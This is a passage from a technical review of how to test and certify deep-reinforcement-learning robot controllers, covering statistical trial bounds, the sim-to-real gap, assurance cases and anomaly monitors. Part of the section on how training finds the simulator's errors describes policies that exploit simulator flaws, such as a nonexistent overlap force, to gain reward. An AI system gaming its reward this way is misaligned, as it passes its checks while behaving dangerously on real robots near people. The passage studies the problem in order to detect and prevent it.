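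Control theorists had worked out the remedy by 2013. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) sets a separate number of validation samples for each round and requires new samples every time. In *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013), the stated probability covers the samples from all rounds together. One way to do this is to allow an error probability of δₖ = 6δ/(π²k²) in round k, because these add up to at most δ however many rounds there are. To show with 99 percent confidence that the probability of failure is at most 1 percent, the first round then needs 508 trials without a failure, the tenth 966 and the hundredth 1,425. *A Statistical Learning Theory Approach for Uncertain Linear and Bilinear Matrix Inequalities* (2013) also finds that the required number of samples rises only mildly with the number of rounds.

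The practical damage to the existing certificates is probably small. A policy that fails 1 percent of the time has only a 0.004 percent chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. If every check required 1,000 successes, the total chance of certifying such a policy would stay within the permitted 1 percent for more than 200 rounds. The published confidence would then be justified by the length of the checks, not by restarting them.

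### Trials that share their conditions

All these formulas assume independent trials. Suppose low sun blinds a robot's camera on one day in ten, and the robot fails every trial on those days and none on other days. A team that runs 3,000 trials on a single day has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. It would claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is 1 in 10. Trials can also share one particular robot, a freshly calibrated sensor, or an operator who always places the object slightly to the left.

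When the dependence is weaker, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per session and ρ the correlation between trials in the same session. With 30 sessions of 100 trials and a correlation of 0.05, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 500 independent trials. Because the divisor grows with m, adding sessions helps more than lengthening them.

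Conditions can also change within a session. Liu and colleagues limited some continuous spinning tests to five per task, partly because the hand's motors heat up after 20 to 30 minutes. Fifty short trials with cool motors do not show how the hand performs after an hour of work.

### A guessed operational profile

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the mixture of situations in the test. If no situation is more than r times as common in service as it was in the test, the failure rate in service is at most r times the bound. Suppose a team tested with 1 percent wet trips and showed a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If 5 percent of trips in service are wet and other conditions are unchanged, the team can claim only a rate below 1 in 200. No such factor exists if service includes a situation that the test left out.

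Curcio and colleagues sample starting states uniformly from the whole region, unlike the states found in any ordinary flight. In twelve dimensions, nearly all of the volume lies close to the surface, and half of the sampled states are in the outermost 6 percent of the radius. The test is therefore severe, but most of its trials start from states that the drone may seldom meet.

### One training run among many

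Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce policies with different failure rates. An operator who installs one fixed network needs to know only how that network behaves, but a researcher who claims that a training method produces reliable policies, or a company that retrains every month, also needs evidence from other runs.

When testers estimate how often a training method produces an acceptable policy, each training run counts as one trial, however many times they run its policy. If three runs out of three produce acceptable policies, the method succeeds at least 37 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence. To claim at least 90 percent with the same confidence, a team needs 29 successes in 29 runs. Abuelsamen suggests a minimum of three runs and says papers should report the results as a range, not a confidence interval. He, Tian and colleagues acknowledge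 that they did not test how their results vary between training runs.

Choosing the policy with the best test score creates another error, because that score tends to overestimate the policy's success rate. Suppose ten policies each succeed 80 percent of the time and a team tests each of them 20 times. The best score will be about 93 percent on average. The team can correct this by testing the chosen policy on new trials.

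### Changes after the test

Strictly, the count of trials restarts from zero after any change to the policy. Even a change outside the network can alter the failure rate. On the simulated Go2, He, Tian and colleagues changed only the risk threshold at which the specially trained policy takes over. The estimated failure rate fell from 2.43 to 1.47 in 10,000 without retraining, and changing the threshold in the other direction would have raised it.

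An improvement in the average can hide new failures. In matched runs, the final Go2 system succeeded in 681 cases where the original policy had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. A team that repeated only the previously failed runs would have missed these new failures.

### What robot papers report

Few papers on robot hands run nearly as many trials as the formulas require. Of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey, 89 include experiments on a real robot, and 19 of these do not state how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. About two thirds of papers from 2025 onwards state the number, compared with about three fifths of earlier papers, but their tests are no larger.

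Some recent work does better. Liu and colleagues ran 50 trials per task and published videos of every single-episode trial. A team at the Toyota Research Institute tested imitation-trained policies with 50 hardware trials and 200 simulated trials for each policy, task and condition. The operators ran the policies in random order without knowing which one they were testing. The team warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

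According to *SMC-ES*, papers on DRL algorithms typically report the average reward over the best stretch near the end of training, across 5 to 10 random seeds. This average can be used to rank algorithms, but it gives no bound on how often any one policy fails.

The time and expense of running trials explain much of this. Abuelsamen proposes a protocol with 57 matched trials and 100 trials on unfamiliar objects for each policy and task. Comparing two policies on three tasks would take 942 trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs. Nobody has yet run the protocol. Even if all 942 trials were independent and none failed, they would only support a claim that the probability of failure is below about 1 in 300.

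## The gap between simulated and deployed behaviour

Most of the large samples behind these assessments come from simulation, including those used in the fuzzing campaigns and for the certificates based on a thousand runs without failure. How well these results apply to a physical robot depends on the reality gap, the difference between simulated and deployed behaviour. Engineers can measure and correct some of the errors that cause this gap, but others come from things nobody thought to model.

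### Where simulation and reality part

Contact causes some of the worst simulation errors. A finger either touches an object or does not, and it can push but not pull, so the equations of motion change abruptly at every touch. Abuelsamen recounts that even in the textbook theory, a rod sliding on rough ground can reach positions for which the equations have no solution, and others for which they have several.

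Simulators approximate the contact between bodies. Many let two bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with a virtual spring, so a simulated finger can sink into the object it holds. Simulators often simplify friction too. In the standard model, the friction force cannot exceed μN in any direction, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the force pressing the surfaces together. If a simulator applies this limit separately along two perpendicular axes, friction can reach √2 · μN along the diagonal, 41 percent above the limit. A grasp that holds in simulation only because of this extra friction will slip on the real robot.

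Motors are another source of error. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque instantly. Real motors lag, gears have play, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter commands in ways that customers cannot inspect. A battery's voltage also drops under load, so the robot has less torque for fast movements, which require the most. In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022), a real robot arm always moved less than the simulated one, partly because its joints had more friction and damping than the model. The researchers made the commands slightly larger and halved the decision rate to one decision per second, which reduced but did not eliminate the difference.

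Delays affect communication as well as computing. Messages between a robot's computers can arrive late or get lost, and many robots respond to a long interruption by slowing to a safe stop. Simulators almost never include this stopping behaviour, so it may first affect a policy after deployment.

Simulated sensor noise often lacks the persistence of real errors. It is also usually constant in size, whereas real errors vary with distance, lighting, temperature and the surface in view. Some sensor errors are simple enough to correct. *Simple Torque-Observation Alignment for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Grasping with a Direct-Drive Gripper* (2026) models the difference between simulated and real torque readings as a scale factor, an offset and random noise. The researchers measured the scale factor on a test bench and added realistic noise to training. They also used changes in torque, rather than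 the torque itself, as input to the policy, which cancels a constant offset. The gripper then grasped, lifted and held objects in 99.0 percent of trials with 21 objects, 12 of which were new to it.

People are much harder to model. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated humans usually follow set patterns with a few basic reactions, which a policy can exploit. For example, if simulated pedestrians always step aside, a delivery robot may learn to drive straight at people. Wear also changes a robot after engineers have matched the simulator to it. A better friction model also won't prepare a robot for objects missing from the simulator, such as tables.

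### How training finds the simulator's errors

Training makes simulator errors more harmful because it searches for whatever behaviour earns the most simulated reward. If overlapping bodies in the simulator produce a force that does not exist in reality, a policy that uses this force to throw a box further will earn more reward than one that does not. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that running such a policy on a real robot can be dangerous.

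Simulator errors can inflate a policy's score even when the policy uses no such trick. Suppose training compares 1,000 ways of walking, each of which would earn 80 points on the real robot, and the simulated score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best simulated score will be about 96, but that gait will still earn 80 on the real robot. Unlike the overestimate from picking the best of several policies after a short test, this one does not shrink with more simulated runs, because the simulator's error for a given gait is the same every time.

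A policy may learn to exploit errors in its training simulator, and a test in the same simulator may not reveal this because the same errors are present. A second simulator with different errors is a better check. Curcio and colleagues' first-stage drone policies, for example, failed to complete the course in a more detailed simulator. Domain randomization also helps, since a policy cannot rely on one exact friction value if the value changes from run to run. It does not protect against an error that all the randomized simulators share, such as treating every object as perfectly rigid.

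### Three ways to measure the gap

The cheapest measurement starts from a recording of the real robot. Engineers feed the recorded actions to the simulator, without letting the policy react, and compare the resulting states with the real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues define the offline replay error over T steps as

E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim,t − s_real,t‖².

Replaying recorded actions in a simulator and comparing the result with the recording requires no new hardware trials, but the error can overstate the gap in operation. Small differences add up during a replay, whereas feedback would correct many of them in operation, as it did for Pei and colleagues' robot hand. Engineers can avoid this accumulation by restarting the simulator from the recorded state at every step. Either way, the measurement covers only situations in the recording, so a log of successful runs cannot be used to check how accurately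 the simulator reproduces crashes.

Engineers can also run the policy both in simulation and on the real robot and compare the success rates. This measures the performance gap directly, but the two rates can match by coincidence. If a robot fails on 10 percent of its trips in both settings, but on ramps in simulation and at doors in reality, the gap is zero even though the simulator is useless for finding where the real robot fails. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a robot arm that had learned its policy by imitation, not DRL. In one set of tests, the policy's average score was 0.98 out of 1 on the real arm and 0.93 in simulation, but the correlation between real and simulated scores on the same tasks was −0.05, so the simulated scores were no help in predicting which tasks would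 go badly.

Success also has to be defined in the same way in simulation and in deployment. A simulator can detect every collision exactly, while an operator in a laboratory may judge by eye. Of the papers on robot hands that Abuelsamen surveyed, 98 state a success criterion and no two criteria are the same, so performance gaps from different papers are hardly comparable.

A third measure is the correlation across several policies. If policy i scores xᵢ in simulation and yᵢ on the robot, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient is

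r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

A value near 1 means that policies with better simulated scores also do better in reality. The following invented figures show how little this implies about the failure rates themselves:

| Policy | Failures per 1,000 simulated trips | Failures per 1,000 real trips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 20 |
| C | 5 | 45 |
| D | 10 | 85 |

The simulator ranks all four policies correctly, and the correlation between simulated and real failure rates is above 0.999. But each policy fails 8 to 12 times as often in reality as in simulation. If the operator accepts at most one failure in 100 trips, all four policies pass in simulation and none passes in reality. An engineer could safely use this simulator to choose between policies, but not to decide whether a policy meets the operator's limit.

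### What a gap does to a guarantee

Even a tiny error per step can undo a guarantee about a whole run. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities of any single event under the two. Let h be an upper limit on this distance between the simulated and the real distribution of the next state, for every state the robot can be in under its fixed policy. The effect on a run of T steps follows from an argument in four steps:

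1. If two distributions are at most h apart, it is possible to draw one outcome from each, in a linked way, so that the outcomes are identical with probability at least 1 − h.
2. Start the simulated and the real robot in the same state and draw their next states in this linked way.
3. As long as all draws so far have been identical, both robots are still in the same state, so the next draw is again identical with probability at least 1 − h.
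4. The two runs are therefore identical throughout with probability at least (1 − h)ᵀ, and in that case either both robots fail or neither does.

The real and simulated failure probabilities can thus differ by no more than

|p_real − p_sim| ≤ 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ ≤ hT.

With h = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, hT is 0.1. If the simulated failure rate is 0.001, the real rate could be between zero and about 0.1. For a walking robot that makes fifty decisions a second, 1,000 steps last only 20 seconds. To reduce the possible error to 0.001, the same size as the simulated rate, h would have to be 0.000001.

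The bound cannot be improved much without further assumptions. If a cause missing from the simulator gives the real robot an extra 0.0001 chance of falling at each step, about 9.5 percent of its runs will end in such a fall.

For most robots, however, the bound is far too pessimistic, because it treats every departure from the simulation as a possible crash. Total variation is also very sensitive to small errors. If the robot's next position has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre in both simulation and reality, a shift of 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre in its average makes h equal to 0.0001. If the simulator has no randomness and its prediction is slightly wrong, h can be 1, the largest possible value.

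The bound also holds if h is the average distance over the states that the real robot visits while running the policy. This matches Aljalbout and colleagues' definition of the dynamics gap if total variation is the measure of difference. The bound may not hold if h is averaged over test states chosen for convenience, because the robot may spend its time in other states.

A failure found in simulation can be useful even if the simulated failure rate is badly wrong, because engineers can try to reproduce it on the real system. Shi and colleagues did this when they toppled a real ANYmal with attacks learned in simulation.

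### Building the measured gap into the model

Instead of trying to eliminate the gap, engineers can measure it on the robot and add it to the model as an uncertainty. A controller that succeeds despite this uncertainty should also cope with reality. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, do this as follows:

1. They send the robot to a random position and give it a random command.
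2. After one time step of the model, they measure the difference between the robot's actual state and the predicted one.
3. They repeat this N times and take the largest difference, Λ.
4. In simulation, they add a random disturbance of size up to Λ at every step and test the controller in random scenarios.

The mathematics behind the guarantee for Λ is the same as for a series of trials without a failure. If the N samples are independent, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the probability that a new sample from the same distribution exceeds Λ is at most ε.

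Akella and colleagues applied the method to small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and to a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a vehicle that drives forwards or backwards and turns. For the wheeled robots, 600 samples gave Λ = 0.198, which covers at least 99.5 percent of differences with 95 percent confidence. A larger sample of 2,400 measurements was consistent with this. For the four-legged robot, they took 100 samples, enough to cover 97 percent.

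They then looked for controllers that reached their goals without a collision in at least 99 percent of the widened simulations, again with 95 percent confidence. These controllers were not trained by DRL, but the method would also work for a learned policy because the verification only requires running the controller. All 40 further hardware runs of the wheeled robots succeeded, as did all 10 of the four-legged robot. By themselves, these runs support success rates of at least 93 percent for the wheeled robots and 74 percent for the four-legged robot.

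The guarantee for Λ covers single steps, so the 99 percent figure does not apply directly to the hardware. A run in these tests can last 200 steps. If each step independently has a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding Λ, 63 percent of such runs contain at least one step outside the model. By this reasoning, Akella and colleagues would need about 60,000 samples instead of 600 for a whole run to stay within the model with 99 percent probability.

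The simulated disturbances are also too mild, because they take a new random value at each step. Along one axis, 200 independent disturbances drawn uniformly between −Λ and Λ typically add up to about 8Λ, but a constant error of Λ, such as one from a worn wheel, adds up to 200Λ over the same number of steps. Finally, the samples come from random commands, and a trained policy may favour the commands for which the model is least accurate.

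A single Λ has to cover the worst differences anywhere. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace it with a function γ(x, u) that can vary with the state x and the command u. For each state variable i, it has to satisfy

|E[f̂ᵢ(x, u, w)] − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u),

where f is a simple mathematical model and f̂ is a detailed simulator with random noise w. The method compares a model with a simulator, so it does not measure the gap to hardware. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality, and leave measurements on real robots to future work.

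To find γ, the function that bounds the gap between the model and the simulator, Sangeerth and colleagues choose a grid of states fine enough that every possible state lies near a grid point. They run the simulator many times from each grid point with each command and compare the average result with the model's prediction. They then use an optimization program to find the smallest function that lies above all these differences. They add one margin to account for the limited number of runs and another for the states between grid points. The second margin requires limits on how quickly the model and the simulator's average response change from one state to the next, and they estimate these limits from data.

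The method was tested on a TurtleBot in the Gazebo simulator, using a controller computed automatically from the model rather than learned. A previous controller, designed with a gap function that ignored the simulator's randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same position.

The accompanying 95.95 percent guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it applies to the average trajectory. If half of a robot's runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, the average trajectory goes safely down the middle. The proof also applies a statistical inequality to one combination of state and command at a time, but a guarantee for a whole journey requires the bound to hold for many combinations together.

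With the published values, the gap function allows a position error of about 11 centimetres per step, but the robot can drive at most 1 centimetre in a step of 0.01 seconds. No controller could guarantee a safe route against worst-case errors about eleven times the robot's maximum movement. The actual design presumably used different values or a longer time step than the paper states. The result of zero collisions in 1,000 runs does not depend on these numbers and is the stronger evidence, though it covers only one starting position in Gazebo.

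### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

If the aim is to estimate a success rate, it is possible to correct the simulator's final answer without modelling its individual errors. Badithela and colleagues run some trials both on the real robot and in simulation, with the same object in the same place, and many more in simulation alone. In the simplest version of their method, the estimate is

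μ̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ).

The first sum runs over the N simulation-only trials, with scores fⱼ, and the second runs over the n pairs, with real scores yᵢ and simulated scores fᵢ. If a delivery robot succeeds in 96 percent of 10,000 simulated trips, and 100 paired trips give 95 successes in simulation and 90 in reality, the paired success rate is 5 percentage points higher in simulation, so the corrected estimate is 96 − 5 = 91 percent.

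If both sets of trials are random samples of the same situations, the estimate is correct on average, however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise. With very many simulations, the variance of the estimate is close to Var(y − f)/n, compared with Var(y)/n for the real trials alone. Because

Var(y − f) = σ_y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_yσ_f,

the simulations help only if the correlation ρ between paired scores is greater than σ_f/(2σ_y). If real and simulated scores vary equally, ρ has to exceed 0.5.

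Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and puts them on a plate or in a box. They used two policies, one trained only with a tomato and the other a general-purpose policy adapted to seven objects. Both learned by imitation, but the calculation uses only scores, so it would be the same for DRL. Each estimate used 60 paired trials.

| Policy tested | Correlation | Real mean | Simulated mean | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Hardware trials saved |
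|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.104 | 0.054 | more than 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.138 | 0.090 | more than 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.932 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The last row shows that this method may not help in assessing a dependable robot. Without the difficult starting position, the general policy nearly always succeeded on the real arm, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores then varied more than the real scores did, and the extra simulations did not narrow the confidence interval.

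A small number of paired trials also cannot show that failures are rare. If the real and simulated robots both succeed in all of 60 paired trials, they could still disagree in almost 5 percent of cases, at 95 percent confidence. Even a million further simulated successes could not then show that the real robot's failure rate is as low as 1 in 1,000. Badithela and colleagues found the same limit when they raised the number of simulations to 50,000. The intervals from their main method had stopped shrinking by about 5,000 simulations, because the remaining uncertainty came from the small number of pairs.

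The correction also assumes that the paired and simulation-only trials cover the same mix of situations. In these experiments, the extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection. The general policy scored 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones, so the extra objects may have been harder, and the paired trials cannot correct for that difference.

Control variates, an alternative method, sometimes gave narrower intervals on artificial data. But as the number of simulations grew, its intervals missed the true value more often than their stated confidence allowed, and a tester with real data could not detect this.

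### A table six millimetres too high

Even small differences between simulation and hardware can matter. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, describes a policy trained in simulation with domain randomization to pick up objects. When the real table was 6 millimetres higher than expected, the robot lifted the object in only 36.7 percent of trials, and a safety stop interrupted it in 53.3 percent.

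Replacing the rigid gripper with a compliant one, which gives way when it presses on something, raised the share of lifts to 63.3 percent and reduced safety stops to 16.7 percent, without any retraining. All four percentages are consistent with 30 trials per gripper. If that was the number, the reduction in safety stops is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 in Fisher's exact test), but the evidence for more lifts is weaker (p = 0.07).

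The policy had trained with a rigid gripper in simulation, so fitting the real robot with a compliant one widened the reality gap, but it narrowed the performance gap. Aljalbout and colleagues argue more generally that a policy can transfer well without an exact simulator if the system tolerates the differences. Slower movements can also help, because they make a robot less sensitive to delays and modelling errors.

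Tolerance of this kind has limits in tasks that demand precision. In *Blind Precise Assembly* (2026), a simulation-trained policy inserts pegs into holes using only the positions of the robot's joints and gripper, with no camera or force sensor. On a real arm, the unchanged policy succeeded in 173 of 237 trials, or 73 percent. Its success rate was 73 to 80 percent for each of five pegs like those in training. For unfamiliar pegs, it was 66 percent with a tighter fit, 66 percent with a larger peg and 72 percent with a taller handle. With about 30 trials per peg, differences of this size could be chance, so the results show that the policy works with unfamiliar pegs but not how much worse it does.

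### Learned controllers in space

Few field tests have published measurements of both simulated and real behaviour. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) report that a policy trained in simulation controlled Astrobee, a free-flying robot aboard the International Space Station. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) notes that a second paper describes the same demonstration, so the two count as one piece of evidence. On ESA's OPS-SAT satellite, engineers tested the software and some wheel commands, but a learned controller never steered the satellite in a closed loop.

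In December 2025, Djebko and colleagues had the InnoCube satellite's learned controller perform two series of manoeuvres, one of seven and one of six, and simulated each manoeuvre for comparison. They counted the satellite as settled once it stayed within 1 degree of its target on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

The simulator did not include several behaviours of the real satellite's reaction wheels. Each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on. Near standstill, the wheels sometimes stopped responding, and their speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. In one earlier manoeuvre, a wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle.

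The controller nevertheless settled in all 13 manoeuvres, with a final accuracy similar to that in simulation. The time it needed was very different. In the first series, settling took 14 to 38 seconds in simulation and 44 to 96 seconds in orbit, so the fastest real manoeuvre was slower than the slowest simulated one. A guarantee that the satellite settles within 40 seconds would have held in every simulated manoeuvre of that series and in none of the real ones. In the second series, which used a variety of turns, the settling times were as follows:

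| Manoeuvre | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (seconds) | 26 | 96 | 48 | 38 | 50 | 44 |
| Orbit (seconds) | 98 | 78 | 102 | 52 | 124 | 66 |

The correlation between the two rows is −0.05, so the simulation did not even predict which turns would take longest. The same reality gap therefore had a serious effect on settling time but did not harm final accuracy. Checking how well a simulator predicts one property does not show how well it predicts another.

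Thirteen successes in 13 manoeuvres would support a success rate of at least 79 percent with 95 percent confidence if the manoeuvres were independent. They took place in two sessions of at most 15 minutes each, so the evidence is weaker than that. InnoCube's standard controller settled in three of seven manoeuvres in the first series and two of six in the second, but this is weak evidence about learned controllers in general, because the satellite's original mission needed a pointing accuracy no finer than 17 degrees and nobody had tuned the standard controller for 1 degree. It would have settled every time with a limit of 2 degrees.

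The accuracy figures also depend on the satellite's own gyroscope. InnoCube has no star tracker, so Djebko and colleagues calculated its orientation by adding up the measured rotation, and the controller used the same calculation. A small constant error in the gyroscope would make the satellite turn slowly away from its target while the telemetry still showed it pointing at it.

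## From test evidence to a decision to deploy

By the end of testing, a team may have a crash rate from simulation, a proof about one region of starting states, a list of repaired failures and a few dozen trials on the real robot. Someone then has to decide whether this evidence is enough to justify deploying the robot. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A regulator or a warehouse's safety manager can check the argument step by step.

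### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for arguing that robots with learned components are safe. The top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, is vague, so the template replaces it with the claim that the system meets a list of safety requirements. It also requires a separate argument that the list is complete and strict enough. The template then divides the requirements into smaller claims until evidence such as a test report can support each one directly. Assumptions also become claims that need their own support.

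Specialists find the requirements by holding a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which they ask what would happen if each flow of data were late, wrong or missing. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to an accident, and use it to divide the permitted accident risk among the components.

The overall limit depends on national rules. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues suggest human performance as a benchmark for learned systems, but note that nobody has collected enough data on how often human divers and operators fail at underwater inspection.

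Their detailed reliability model covers image classifiers, whose failures are easy to count one input at a time. The upper part of the template also suits a DRL policy, but the evidence at the bottom must come from whole runs of the policy.

### A case for a warehouse robot

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels through a warehouse where people work. An emergency stop, separate from the policy, brakes the robot when its laser scanner detects something too close. The top claim is that the robot hits a person on at most one trip in a million.

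| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete | HAZOP, accident records of similar robots | Hazards nobody has thought of |
| The test conditions match the warehouse | Logs of floors, lighting and traffic | Changes since the survey |
| The policy drives at a person on at most 1 trip in 1,000 | 2,995 simulated trips without a failure | Whether real people move like simulated ones |
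| Simulated trips predict real ones | Paired trials | Rare failures, which a few dozen pairs seldom include |
| Sensor noise within a stated limit causes no collision | Reachable sets, fuzzing, learned attacks | Errors in the model, failures the searches missed |
| The emergency stop works at least 999 times in 1,000 | 2,995 successful braking tests | Situations the policy creates but the tests left out |
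| The policy and the emergency stop fail independently | Separate sensors, inspection of the design | Causes that affect both, such as dust |
| The other claims remain true | Monitors, incident log, new tests after changes | Slow changes that the monitors miss |

If the policy and the emergency stop fail independently, the collision risk is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. With 95 percent confidence in each 1/1,000 bound, the team can be at least 90 percent confident that both hold.

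Now suppose the policy and the emergency stop use the same scanner, and on one trip in 100,000 dust blinds it while a person is in the way. Both then fail, and the total risk rises to about 11 in a million, eleven times the limit. More trials of the policy alone would not reduce it, because the shared scanner causes nearly all of it.

### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to gather the evidence while a component is still in development. AMLAS, from the University of York, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and a failed check sends the team back to an earlier stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a pedestrian-detecting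 emergency brake and reports that it yields 34 pieces of safety evidence.

AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts it to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. The data stage now produces plans instead of fixed datasets. These plans cover training, the developers' own tests and verification by a separate team, whose plan the developers may not see. Because a policy may control the whole vehicle, its safety requirements can be the same as the vehicle's.

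The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements. It must have at least a 60 percent probability of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle on at most 10 percent of missions. The verification team tested random starts and, separately, starts 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. The team also built a Markov chain from 5,000 runs and analysed it with the model checker PRISM.

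| Measure | Developers' test (1,000 runs) | Random starts (500) | Starts near the obstacle (250) | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collisions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two of its requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the team did not approve it and recommended returning to the data stage. A single average over random starts would have hidden this weakness.

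The evidence for random starts is also weaker than the paper suggests. At 95 percent confidence, a success rate of 60.4 percent in 5,000 runs shows only that the true rate is at least 59.3 percent. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the test result is an average. With an average of 15.5 steps, half the missions could spend 31 steps in unsafe zones and the other half none. An assurance case makes such mismatches easier to find because it puts the claim next to its evidence.

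For the deployment stage, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor the assumptions behind the case. If a team has tested a component only in daylight, for example, the system should measure the light level and hand over control when it gets too dark. They also require a log of erroneous behaviour. AMLAS-RL extends this log to sequences of states, because a policy's mistake may begin long before a collision.

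### Monitors for unfamiliar situations

A light meter checks one known assumption. More general monitors learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when sensor readings depart from it. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) trained such a monitor on simulated runs of DRL policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid. For each body-sensor reading, a network predicts an expected value and a normal spread. The less likely a reading is under this prediction, the higher its score, so a small deviation in a normally steady joint can score higher than a large one in a joint that always varies. The alarm sounds if any score exceeds the highest calibration score by five standard deviations, or if the average score exceeds its own threshold.

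In simulation, Munn and colleagues allowed false alarms in 0.5 percent of normal runs. Their monitor then detected 67 to 75 percent of disturbed runs, depending on the task, compared with 30 to 44 percent for the strongest competitor. On the real robot, it detected 89 percent of 63 disturbed runs, missing about seven. The 15 normal runs on the robot were too few to confirm such a low false-alarm rate. Even if none had raised an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 18 percent.

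Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is only 0.5 percent of normal trips. Suppose something is wrong on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor detects 72 percent of these problems. Over 100,000 trips, it catches 72 problems, misses 28 and raises about 500 false alarms, so about seven in eight alarms are false. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can teach operators to ignore alerts.

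Calibrating a monitor on a robot with a faulty sensor can also hide the fault. A team can calibrate Munn and colleagues' monitor with a few minutes of operation on the real robot, which removes constant differences from the simulator. If the orientation sensor is already off by 3 degrees during calibration, the monitor will treat that error as normal. A monitor calibrated in simulation can still detect the offset, but it may also react to harmless differences. A team can use the version calibrated in simulation to inspect the robot before work and the version calibrated on the robot during operation.

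Improving monitors also requires better tests. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for unfamiliar inputs use separate images or tables, whereas a policy works in a closed loop. Its own demonstration uses a lunar-landing game. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* tested whether comparing forward and backward predictions of a robot's movements would improve detection, and found no advantage. An elaborate signal may therefore add nothing to a simple prediction of the next state.

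### Twenty-one agents, eight perturbations

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, monitor how well a policy's observations and actions predict what happens next. Their measure is

P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)),

where S is the observation, A the action and S′ the next observation. The entropy H measures how unpredictable a quantity is, and the mutual information I measures how much S and A together reveal about S′. P cannot exceed 0.5, because I can be no larger than H(S′) or than H(S) + H(A), and the smaller of these is at most half their sum.

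The researchers trained 21 policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using two DRL algorithms. During normal running, P was about 0.33. They then tested each policy under eight perturbations: three levels of actuator noise, two of sensor noise, two of external force, and a 10 percent increase in gravity. The monitor raised an alarm when P or any of three related measures moved more than three standard deviations from its normal average. It detected 89.3 percent of the 168 cases. The same rule detected 73.2 percent when applied to P alone and 44.0 percent when applied to the reward.

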